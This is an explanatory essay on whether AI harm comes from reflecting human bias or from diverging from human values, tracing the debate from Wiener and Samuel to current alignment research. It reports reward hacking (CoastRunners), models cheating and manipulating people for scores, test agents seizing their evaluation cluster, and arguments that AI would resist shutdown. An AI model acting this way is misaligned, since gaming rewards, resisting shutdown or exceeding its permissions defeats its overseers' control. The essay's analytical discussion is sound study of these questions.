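# Does AI Reflect Human Bias or Diverge from Human Values?

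## What do the two views claim?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where those dangers come from. According to the *reflection view*, AI causes harm mainly by reproducing human bias and the economic structure of the society that builds it. Supporters point to software that already treats some groups worse than others in courts, hospitals and hiring. According to the *divergence view*, the most serious danger is that AI systems will pursue goals people do not share. Supporters of this view point to systems that cheat on their assigned tasks, and they expect more capable systems to behave worse.

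Both views depend on ideas about what training does to a machine. Most of the current argument is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm changes the strengths of these connections (the *weights*) when the network makes mistakes, and that the network gradually picks up patterns no programmer described.

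The first stage is *pretraining*. Developers gather an enormous body of text, most of it by human authors, filter out duplicates and some harmful material, and cut the rest into tokens, short chunks often the length of a common word. The model receives a stretch of tokens and predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every candidate. The algorithm then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token the author wrote. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to zero.

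This formula matters for the reflection view because a model gets the best possible pretraining score by perfectly copying the habits of the text, good and bad. If 80% of the people who write "the nurse said that" go on to write "she", the average penalty is lowest for a model that gives "she" a probability of exactly 80%. Pretraining covers billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and yields what developers call a base model. *Notice On Model Training* (2024), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete feature.

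*Post-training* turns the base model into a product. Developers may give it examples of good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), reviewers compare several answers to the same prompt, and the model receives a reward for answers that they prefer or that a second model predicts they would prefer. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the human judge with a program that checks the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that, since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

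Pretraining scores a model on how closely its output resembles what people wrote. Reinforcement learning then scores it on the result it achieves, even if it gets there in a way no person would.

### Proxies, bias and alignment

A reviewer's rating is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that developers train a system to increase in place of what they actually want. Developers can't measure an answer's helpfulness directly, so some proxy is hard to avoid. But a system can score well on a proxy without doing what its developers want, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose designers check only for visible dirt. The robot would score as well by pushing dirt under the sofa as by removing it. The paper also describes a real case, in which researchers trained an AI agent to maximise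 its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent kept circling, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race.

In statistics, "bias" means a systematic error, as when a scale always reads a kilogram heavy. *Social bias* is a systematic disadvantage to a group that people would reject on reflection. The model that gives "she" an 80% chance makes no statistical error about its training text, but it would be socially biased if a hospital used it to shortlist nurses and it marked men down. Gabriel and Ghazavi collect cases from real systems: language software that linked jobs to gender stereotypes and so put women at a disadvantage, racially skewed parole recommendations, and face-analysis programs that performed poorly for women and for people who were not white.

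*Alignment* is agreement between what an AI system does and some stated target, and *misalignment* is the lack of that agreement. Neither term means much until someone names the target. Gabriel and Ghazavi distinguish alignment with a person's instructions, with their intentions, with their preferences, and with values, meaning whatever ought to be promoted. A system can meet one of these targets and fail another. King Midas got what he asked for but not what he intended. A chatbot that writes a convincing fake review for a shopkeeper satisfies his instructions, intentions and preferences, but it is not aligned with values, because the review deceives shoppers. Much of the literature refers simply to alignment with "human values", but the meaning of that phrase remains under-examined, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026).

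### The reflection view

The reflection view makes one claim about what causes harm from AI and another about which harm matters most. The first claim is that AI systems do harm because they carry forward what people already do, either through the data or through the aims of the companies that build and sell them.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who wrote *The AI Mirror*, made the case about data to New Humanist in 2024, calling AI systems "mathematical mirrors of our minds". In her comparison, the training data is the light, the algorithm is the surface of the glass, and the output is a reflection of patterns in the data. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) made the economic case in a statement responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. DAIR argued that the harms follow from the acts of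 people and corporations, and that the race towards larger systems is a series of decisions made for profit. If DAIR is right, unprejudiced training data would still leave much of the problem in place, because companies would still decide whose work to take and whose job to replace.

The DAIR statement puts present harms first: the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It treats the "hypothetical risks" of powerful digital minds as a distraction. Vallor also holds the reflection view, but she worries more about the future. She fears that a machine that can reflect only the past will, if people let it plan for them, keep them on economic and political paths that they need to leave.

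Some defenders of the view have tied it to a low opinion of what AI can do. Vallor said in 2024 that AI mirrors do not reason or understand at all, and cited models that failed an absurdly easy puzzle about taking a goat across a river. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that by November 2026 AI had fuelled a surge of mathematical advances in a single month that the AI researcher Paul Christiano rated above those of the whole previous decade. This progress undermines the inference that AI is too weak to be dangerous except by reproducing prejudice. It leaves the claim about cause largely intact, since a highly capable system can still reproduce prejudice.

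### The divergence view

The divergence view holds that problems start with the gap between a proxy and the thing it stands for. Training rewards outward behaviour rather than installing a chosen goal, and more than one internal goal can produce the same good behaviour during training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes the version of this view in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Suppose that developers reward a system when people express approval. Once it has more power than it had in training, the system might find that drugging people is the best way to secure those expressions. Or training might leave it with a strange preference whose satisfaction is as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, satisfies a taste that once guided people to energy-rich food but supplies almost no energy.

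Christiano, who co-invented RLHF, gives a more empirical version in lectures introduced by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the argument that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Saying that a machine "wants" something is contentious, but the argument requires only that systems reliably steer towards high scores by means their developers would forbid.

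On this view, the most important harm is an irreversible loss of human control. According to BetaKit, Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean a situation such as one in which AI has overpowered governments and makes the decisions humans used to make. He told his audience that there is a high risk of this within three years, and he puts the chance at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. An AI system would not have to be malicious to cause a catastrophe. Gabriel and Ghazavi, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explain that catastrophe could be a by-product of a system's pursuit of some other objective.

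Cheating on a test is a long way from overthrowing a government, as Christiano's own leading example shows. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, but he grants that it lacked two escalations: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over fully.

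### Why the views seem to conflict

The two views appear to contradict each other, since one is a worry that AI is too much like us and the other that it is too little like us. Vallor draws this contrast herself when she compares people who treat ChatGPT as a fearsome new competitor to a kitten that fights its own reflection. *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror* (Lee, 2025) sums up her position as AI being "less like an alien cognizer than like a mirror".

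The two views also seem to call for conflicting remedies. Training a system to copy people more faithfully makes matters worse if the danger is that AI resembles them, but seems protective if the danger is that it differs from them. The views also conflict over responsibility. The DAIR statement holds the builders of AI accountable and warns that talk of digital minds lets them avoid responsibility, whereas the divergence view cannot be stated without some talk of what the machine is steering towards.

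Part of the conflict comes from the word "us", which can refer to people's *actual conduct*, meaning what they do, say and choose, including what they regret, or to their *endorsed values*, meaning what they would stand by after informed reflection. A system could closely resemble people's conduct but depart from their endorsed values, and it would then be both too like us and too unlike us, without contradiction. Whether real systems fail in this way is a separate question that depends on how the two views are related.

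### Rivals, independent truths, or one failure

The two views may be rivals, so that support for one counts against the other. They could disagree about cause. If researchers traced every apparent case of a machine pursuing its own ends to a human example in the data or an instruction from its owners, the reflection view would explain every case and the other view would be unnecessary. They could also disagree about importance, even if both are right about cause. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument: attention to unlikely catastrophes draws talent and money away from harms that already fall on marginalised people. Supporting this argument would require evidence from budgets and careers that work on one problem takes resources from the other. Even then, both dangers could be real, because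 the evidence would only show that resources are scarce.

Alternatively, both views may be true and describe separate mechanisms. The CoastRunners agent was trained to maximize a score and had no prejudiced text to copy. A parole tool that learns from skewed records does harm even though it is designed only to predict accurately. The best test would be to fix one fault and see whether the other changes. If cleaner data reduced stereotyping but not reward hacking, and better scoring reduced reward hacking but not stereotyping, there would be good reason to count two problems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the company's intentions for its model, lists both among the biggest risk factors for a global catastrophe, as AI with goals that more careful training would have avoided and AI that serves some narrow class of people. That is a developer's judgement about risk and is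 not evidence that the causes are separate.

The two views may also describe the same failure. Gabriel and Ghazavi lean towards this position when they call biased algorithms a case of "social value misalignment", because such systems fail to do what a society wants of them. Suppose that a firm trains a program to pick the applicants whom its past managers would have picked. The program reproduces the managers' prejudices, as the reflection view predicts. But the managers' choices were only a proxy for ability, so by copying them the program departs from its purpose, as the divergence view predicts. Treating the two faults as one is only a choice of words unless some prediction follows from it, such as that a single repair will change both faults, or that behaviour that looks alien will turn out to have a human source.

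In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on varying amounts of text about how AI behaves. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave notably more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This suggests that some AI behavior that seems to depart from human goals may be imitation of what people write about AI. However, the models were small by current standards, and the experiment varied the text but not the reward, so it doesn't show how much of the cheating that worries Christiano has the same origin. The relation between the two views may also depend on the kind of harm.

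### Why "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are only rough labels

People often call the reflection view *AI ethics* and the divergence view *AI safety*, after the research communities where each is most common. These names are partly apt. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers point to social and technical systems that encode and amplify historical inequities.

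The two views match the fields of AI safety and AI ethics only loosely. *Whose Safety?* (2026) defines AI safety to include misuse and help with chemical or biological weapons. A chatbot that gives a terrorist good instructions is doing what its user wants, so the problem isn't divergence from the user. The paper's definition of AI ethics includes privacy loss and unaccountable decisions, which need not involve social bias. *Whose Safety?* also finds that research on race falls under ethics, but concedes that this is partly true by construction, because its definitions place most work on social bias there.

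Individual researchers do not fit neatly into one field either. Roytburg and Miller classified 6,442 papers by keyword and found that only 9.5% mixed the vocabularies of the two fields, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn against the caricatures that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, which gives overriding moral weight to the far future, and that AI ethics amounts to making algorithms fair. The boundary between the fields also shifts from year to year. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, but Bengio and colleagues left it out in 2026 when they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

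## How did the two views develop?

Both views are older than the research communities that now defend them. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, argued in the journal *Science* about whether a machine can do anything its makers did not put into it. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers, and Wiener used such programs as his main evidence.

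### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how a game-playing program chooses its moves. It assigns numbers to features of a position, such as the pieces won or lost and how freely the rest can move, and multiplies each number by a weight. With features *f* and weights *w*, a simple version is score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, and the program makes the move with the highest score. In the most basic programs, a person sets the weights permanently. A learning program periodically stops playing to review the record of earlier games and work out which weights fit the wins better than the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the programs clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them.

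Wiener took this as a reason to reject the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. The belief was comforting because it seemed to imply that people could always step in and change the machine's course. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he thought they might do so only long after it had finished its work. An operator could therefore have an off switch and not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense the position of his own body.

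In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. He may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, generals want a machine to decide when to launch missiles. They can't train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules in a way that destroys the country. Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

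Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

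The two men disagreed less about how machines work than their tone suggests. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes the checkers weights well enough, because they followed from rules he had written, even though he could not have listed them beforehand. Wiener never claimed that the weights came from anywhere else. They disagreed mainly about whether people control whatever follows from their instructions. Samuel would presumably have called the ruin of the bottle factory the owner's mistake, and Wiener could agree while pointing out that the owner was still ruined.

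Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in a review of one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That is very close to the reflection view. Samuel endorsed it but was optimistic, since he thought the fears had proved largely unjustified and that computers had done a great deal of good. People who hold the reflection view today agree with him about where a machine's behaviour comes from but don't share his optimism.

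### Wiener on factories and profit

Wiener is now often read only as a forerunner of the divergence view. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, describes a striking overlap between the 1960 article and the themes of that online forum, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. The overlap is real, but Wiener had spent the previous decade worrying at least as much about employers and governments.

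In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (revised edition, 1954), Wiener blamed the factory system for some of the worst effects of the industrial revolution. Factories came before powered machinery, he noted, because they let owners impose discipline on people who had worked at home. The machine factories that followed probably did the most damage, by crowding the cities and emptying the countryside. They concentrated work in one place partly because a single power source had to drive all the machines through long lines of shafting. Wiener thought that if small electric motors had existed from the start, industries such as spinning and weaving could have kept much of their work in the home and still produced on a large scale. He expected automation to cause similar suffering. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay he wrote for The New York Times in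 1949, which the paper never ran. In it, he predicted mass unemployment and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" once factories could run almost without employees.

Wiener's 1954 book also extends the word "machine" to institutions. He argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that the parts are alive. He described corporations, armies and government bureaus as "machines of flesh and blood". A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined a machine that would govern whole states. Wiener feared that some group of people would use such a machine to control everyone else, though he thought it was far too crude to seize power by itself. Yet a few pages later he warned that a machine which learns is in no way obliged to make the decisions people would have made, or would accept.

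*God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) contains the same mixture. Wiener called it a sin, a modern form of sorcery, to use automation for personal profit or to unleash nuclear war. He suspected that some of the people who most admired machines wanted to escape blame for dangerous decisions by handing them to a device with a "presumed objectivity". Critics of risk scores in criminal courts made a similar complaint half a century later. But Wiener also wrote that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals unless people design it to, and that designers would then have to foresee every step instead of correcting course as they went.

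### The divergence view, 2000 to 2019

Wiener's second worry became a research programme only around the turn of the century. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he had decided that the hard part was giving such a system acceptable goals. In a 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he warned readers against picturing an AI as a person. He argued that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so nobody should expect an AI to have human kindness or resentment. On his account, the machine would be indifferent to people and might use the matter they are made of for something else, though critics often wrongly attribute to him the film plot in which robots come to hate their makers.

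In the same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives*. Starting from the rational agent of economic theory, he argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal, unless its designers took steps to prevent this. His example was a chess-playing robot, which would have a reason to stop people from switching it off because it could then win no more games, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed both lines of thought in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought them to a wide public.

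Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading textbook on AI, turned the worry into a criticism of his own field. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he attacked what he called the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He quoted Wiener's warning about purposes and proposed building machines that are uncertain what people want and learn about it from their behaviour. One of his examples was the algorithms that social media companies already used on a very large scale to maximise clicks. He argued that such an algorithm can get more clicks by nudging users towards tastes that are easier to predict. The divergence view's best-known book of that year therefore dealt with existing systems, although critics often say the view concerns only imaginary future machines. Russell's example was also close to the harms that the other side was documenting.

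### The reflection view, 1980 to 2021

The reflection view came from people who studied computers in use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) traces the study of algorithmic bias to early writing on the social effects of automation, such as Langdon Winner's in 1980, and to separate technical attempts to measure fairness, including a 1984 "fairness index". By the late 1990s, algorithmic bias was a distinct academic field.

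Its founding paper was *Bias in Computer Systems*, by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, which appeared in 1996. They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they sorted such bias into three kinds by its source:

- *Preexisting bias* has its roots in social institutions and practices, or in the attitudes of the people who design the system.
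- *Technical bias* arises from technical constraints. A travel agent's screen can show only a few flights at a time, so whichever airline the ranking puts first has an advantage.
- *Emergent bias* arises in use, when a system meets people or circumstances its designers did not plan for. A cash machine with written instructions puts some customers at a disadvantage if a bank installs it where many people can't read.

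Strictly speaking, only preexisting bias reflects human prejudice. The bank in the example may have no prejudice at all. Friedman and Nissenbaum had therefore already allowed for unfair outcomes that nobody intended and that were not part of any earlier practice, so it is a caricature to describe this tradition as blaming unfair outcomes only on the makers' bigotry.

Journalists and auditors brought the subject to the public. In 2016 Julia Angwin and three colleagues at ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. They reported that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had marked Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis, and researchers were soon arguing over which measure of fairness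 to use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Later that year Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extended the criticism to language models, which had grown from 340 million parameters for Google's BERT in 2019 to 1.57 trillion for its Switch-C in 2021. Developers trained these models on whatever text they could gather from the web. Bender and colleagues argued that this text, despite its volume, doesn't represent everyone. Young people and people in rich countries write more of it, and the methods for collecting and filtering it narrow the range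 further. As a result, they wrote, racist, misogynistic and ageist opinions are more common in the American and British English data than in the population, and models trained on the data may amplify them further. The familiar image of AI as a mirror, which Vallor later adopted, therefore slightly understates the distortion they describe.

Bender and colleagues also objected on economic and environmental grounds. By one estimate, training one model, including an automated search for the best network design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit from the models. The researchers asked developers to budget for choosing and documenting their data, and to collect no more than they could document.

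The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues wrote that very large models bring new risks, partly because people read meaning into fluent text that has none. Readers sometimes take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply nearly the opposite, that language models are too simple to be dangerous. Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she founded DAIR.

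### Rival essays and a shared book

By then writers had begun to set the two views against each other. In 2017 the science-fiction author Ted Chiang suggested that technology executives who feared a ruthless superintelligence were really describing capitalism. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, titled a 2019 essay for the World Economic Forum *AI isn't dangerous, but human bias is*. The title presents the two views as mutually exclusive, as Samuel's reply to Wiener had done.

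Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, published in 2020, treats the two views as parts of one subject. Christian, a science writer, interviewed researchers from both communities, and his introduction describes three cases together: language software that had learned gender stereotypes from its training text, the COMPAS scores, and the CoastRunners agent. The first part of the book covers biased data, fairness and transparency, and later parts cover reward-driven agents and machines that try to infer what people want. In Christian's view, these topics are connected by the difficulty of getting a machine that learns from examples or rewards to do what people meant. He makes this case mostly by telling the stories together, and readers could accept that the stories belong in the same book but still doubt that the problems share a cause.

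### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, an open letter brought the two communities into direct conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. The institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, has since collected 31,810 signatures. The letter opens with the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. It supports this with a list of research that begins with *Stochastic Parrots* and includes work by Bostrom, Russell and Christian.

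*Stochastic Parrots* had warned of serious risks, but it had also denied that language models understand language at all, so it gave weak support to a warning about human-competitive minds. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on the paper were unhappy with the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

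She and her co-authors went further in a reply published through DAIR on 31 March. They described the letter as fearmongering and hype, and traced its concerns to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. They also argued that talk of digital minds encourages people to trust chatbot output uncritically. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people AI already affects, including migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

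This criticism is only partly fair. The letter does address some ongoing harms, though DAIR complained that it addressed none. Its first question is whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, its second is about jobs, and its proposals include outside audits and legal liability for harm. But it leaves out discrimination, the treatment of workers and the taking of data, which are large omissions for a document that cites *Stochastic Parrots* first. The charge of longtermism fits the institute's reputation better than the text, which doesn't mention the trillions of future digital people that the DAIR statement brings up.

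Defenders of the letter could be unfair in return. The DAIR group, for example, also opposed letting AI development run on. It endorsed the letter's call for ways to mark synthetic media and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. It objected to the letter's language of "adapting" to AI because, in its view, this made the race sound inevitable. That May, CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, about earlier critics at the company such as Gebru. He replied that their concerns were not as existentially serious as the prospect of machines more intelligent than people taking over. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

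### Since 2023

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, is the most detailed criticism of the divergence view's origins. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements motivate the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and that the movements descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say the same discriminatory attitudes persist among the people building AGI, who use the language of safety to avoid accountability while their products harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

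Along with the acronym, Gebru and Torres's paper contains an engineering argument. They say that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose against that purpose, but that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. They recommend building AI for specific tasks. Someone who expects AGI to escape control could accept both the argument and the recommendation without accepting their account of the history.

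The historical criticism also applies best to people who want to build AGI and promise to make it safe, but many supporters of the divergence view now want nobody to build it. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures.

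Some organisations have tried to bring the two communities together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose leaders include Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute had already joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in an October 2023 letter asking for American legislation on both present harms and emerging threats. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns that companies racing to replace people will concentrate power "in unaccountable institutions", a complaint the DAIR group had made against the industry three years earlier.

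## What does each side mean by human values?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both criticize AI systems for violating "human values", but they took the phrase from different fields. Safety researchers borrowed much of their vocabulary from economics, which infers what people value from what they choose. Ethics researchers drew more on the study of technology in society, which often focuses on the values of the people who designed or funded a technology.

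### Six possible targets

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) separates six things an AI system could be aligned with. Suppose that a man who drinks more than he would like tells a shopping assistant to "order the usual". What the assistant should buy depends on the target:

- *Instructions*: it repeats last week's order exactly, including a birthday cake.
- *Expressed intentions*: it leaves out the cake and orders his normal groceries and beer.
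- *Revealed preferences*: it notices that he buys a little more beer each week, and adds some.
- *Informed preferences*: it orders the amount of beer he would want if he were thinking clearly and knew what the beer was doing to his liver.
- *Interests*: it orders what is best for him, whether or not he would ever want it.
- *Values*: it does what it morally ought to do by the standards of a person or society, which might mean avoiding goods made with forced labour.

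Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, sees problems with aligning AI to either instructions or intentions. A system that follows instructions can take them too literally, as happened when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. To act on intentions, a system needs a good grasp of language and custom, and a very fast system can't keep stopping to ask people what they mean. People can also intend something foolish or cruel.

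Revealed preferences appeal to engineers because records of behaviour are plentiful and economists have studied these preferences for decades. But many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. A man who regularly buys beer may love it, have an addiction he wants to be rid of, or be shopping for his neighbour. Everyday choices also reveal little about what people would want in an emergency.

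Gabriel's moral objections to revealed preferences are more serious. People choose things that harm them, and some want to control or hurt others. Preferences are also *adaptive*. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less because they have reconciled themselves to deprivation. A system that satisfied their preferences would keep giving them less. In this way, social bias can enter a system that does exactly what its users' choices indicate.

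Informed preferences avoid mistakes of fact and reasoning, but nobody can observe them directly, so researchers have to correct the behaviour they do observe and need a standard for doing so. Gabriel also cites David Hume's view that a fully informed, consistent person can still want to do harm. People agree more widely about interests, such as health, security and education. But stealing may be in a person's interest, and a list of interests doesn't settle how to trade one person's against another's, or whether animals and future generations count. Values can cover all of this, but someone has to decide which values to use and who chooses them. Gabriel prefers principles that combine several of these targets and that people reach through a fair process.

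Revealed preferences summarize what people actually do. Informed preferences are close to the values people endorse, and so are a society's moral beliefs if its members have thought them through. Interests don't exactly match either what people do or what they endorse, because something can be good for a person who would never choose or endorse it.

### Values in roads and institutions

Gabriel's targets are all standards outside the machine that its behaviour should meet. Scholars of science and technology studies, who examine how technologies and societies shape each other, start with the values already in the machine. They hold that people build values into artefacts and institutions, often without meaning to.

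Gabriel and Ghazavi retell the field's best-known example, from Langdon Winner's 1980 article. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who planned much of twentieth-century New York, built low bridges that limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier public spaces, though later scholars have disputed this. The example of Interstate 20 in Atlanta is better supported, because Mayor Bill Hartsfield described its route as "the boundary between the white and Negro communities". A motorway has no goals, but it can harm the people who live beside it even if every driver gets where they want to go.

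Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the 1996 paper on biased computer systems, helped develop this idea into a design method called *value sensitive design*. She and David Hendry define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with a focus on morality. Designers who use the method consult everyone a product will significantly affect, including people who will never use it. Gabriel's six targets, by contrast, are mainly for cases with one person and one machine.

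The approach also raises questions that come before the choice of a target. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, asks whether having a machine rank résumés is disrespectful to job applicants in general. If it is, making the ranking fairer wouldn't remove the disrespect.

However, knowing that a technology embodies someone's values doesn't settle whether those values are good, since a wheelchair ramp embodies values too. Tasioulas makes a similar point about Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who has urged people to focus less on ethics and more on power. Her objections to concentrated power depend on equality, justice and democracy, which he points out are themselves ethical values or need ethical values to defend them. Like alignment researchers, critics of a biased system therefore need a standard to judge it by, and in practice they usually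 appeal to something like endorsed values.

### A review of 94 alignment papers

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, an August 2026 review by Andrew Smart and colleagues, suggests that most technical work up to 2024 relied on preferences anyway. The team started with four highly cited papers on training AI with human feedback and found 576 papers on "value alignment" from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of them. They ranked these by citations, dropped papers that used the term only in passing, and kept 94. Two reviewers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

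They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. In 91%, the researchers did not name a particular group whose values the system should follow. About 87% used utility maximisation, in which a system aims for the highest score on a single numerical scale of desirability. Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people had rated a model's answers, and the number was usually under 100.

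All four starting papers belong to the RLHF tradition, which explains some of these results, because RLHF works by learning preferences and maximising a score. Smart and colleagues call the 87% figure unsurprising for this reason. The 82% and 87% therefore describe one influential branch of alignment research up to 2024 better than they describe the divergence view as a whole. The 79% is more informative, because nothing about RLHF stops researchers from defining their terms, but it is less precise than it looks. The reviewers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, but "most papers" is still a safer reading than 79%.

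Some researchers leave values undefined on purpose. In a 2023 paper quoted in the review, OpenAI researchers assume that nobody needs to solve the hard philosophical questions about human values before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. Gabriel calls this kind of aim *minimalist*, meaning that the goal is to tie the system to some plausible account of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes. A *maximalist* wants the correct or best account.

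Minimalism, which leaves human values undefined, is reasonable for someone whose main fear is human extinction, because extinction is bad under nearly any account of those values. It is much less useful for judging a biased résumé screener or parole score, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Leaving values undefined is therefore a smaller problem for the divergence view than for the reflection view, which may be one reason so many alignment researchers have been content to do it.

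### The case against preferences

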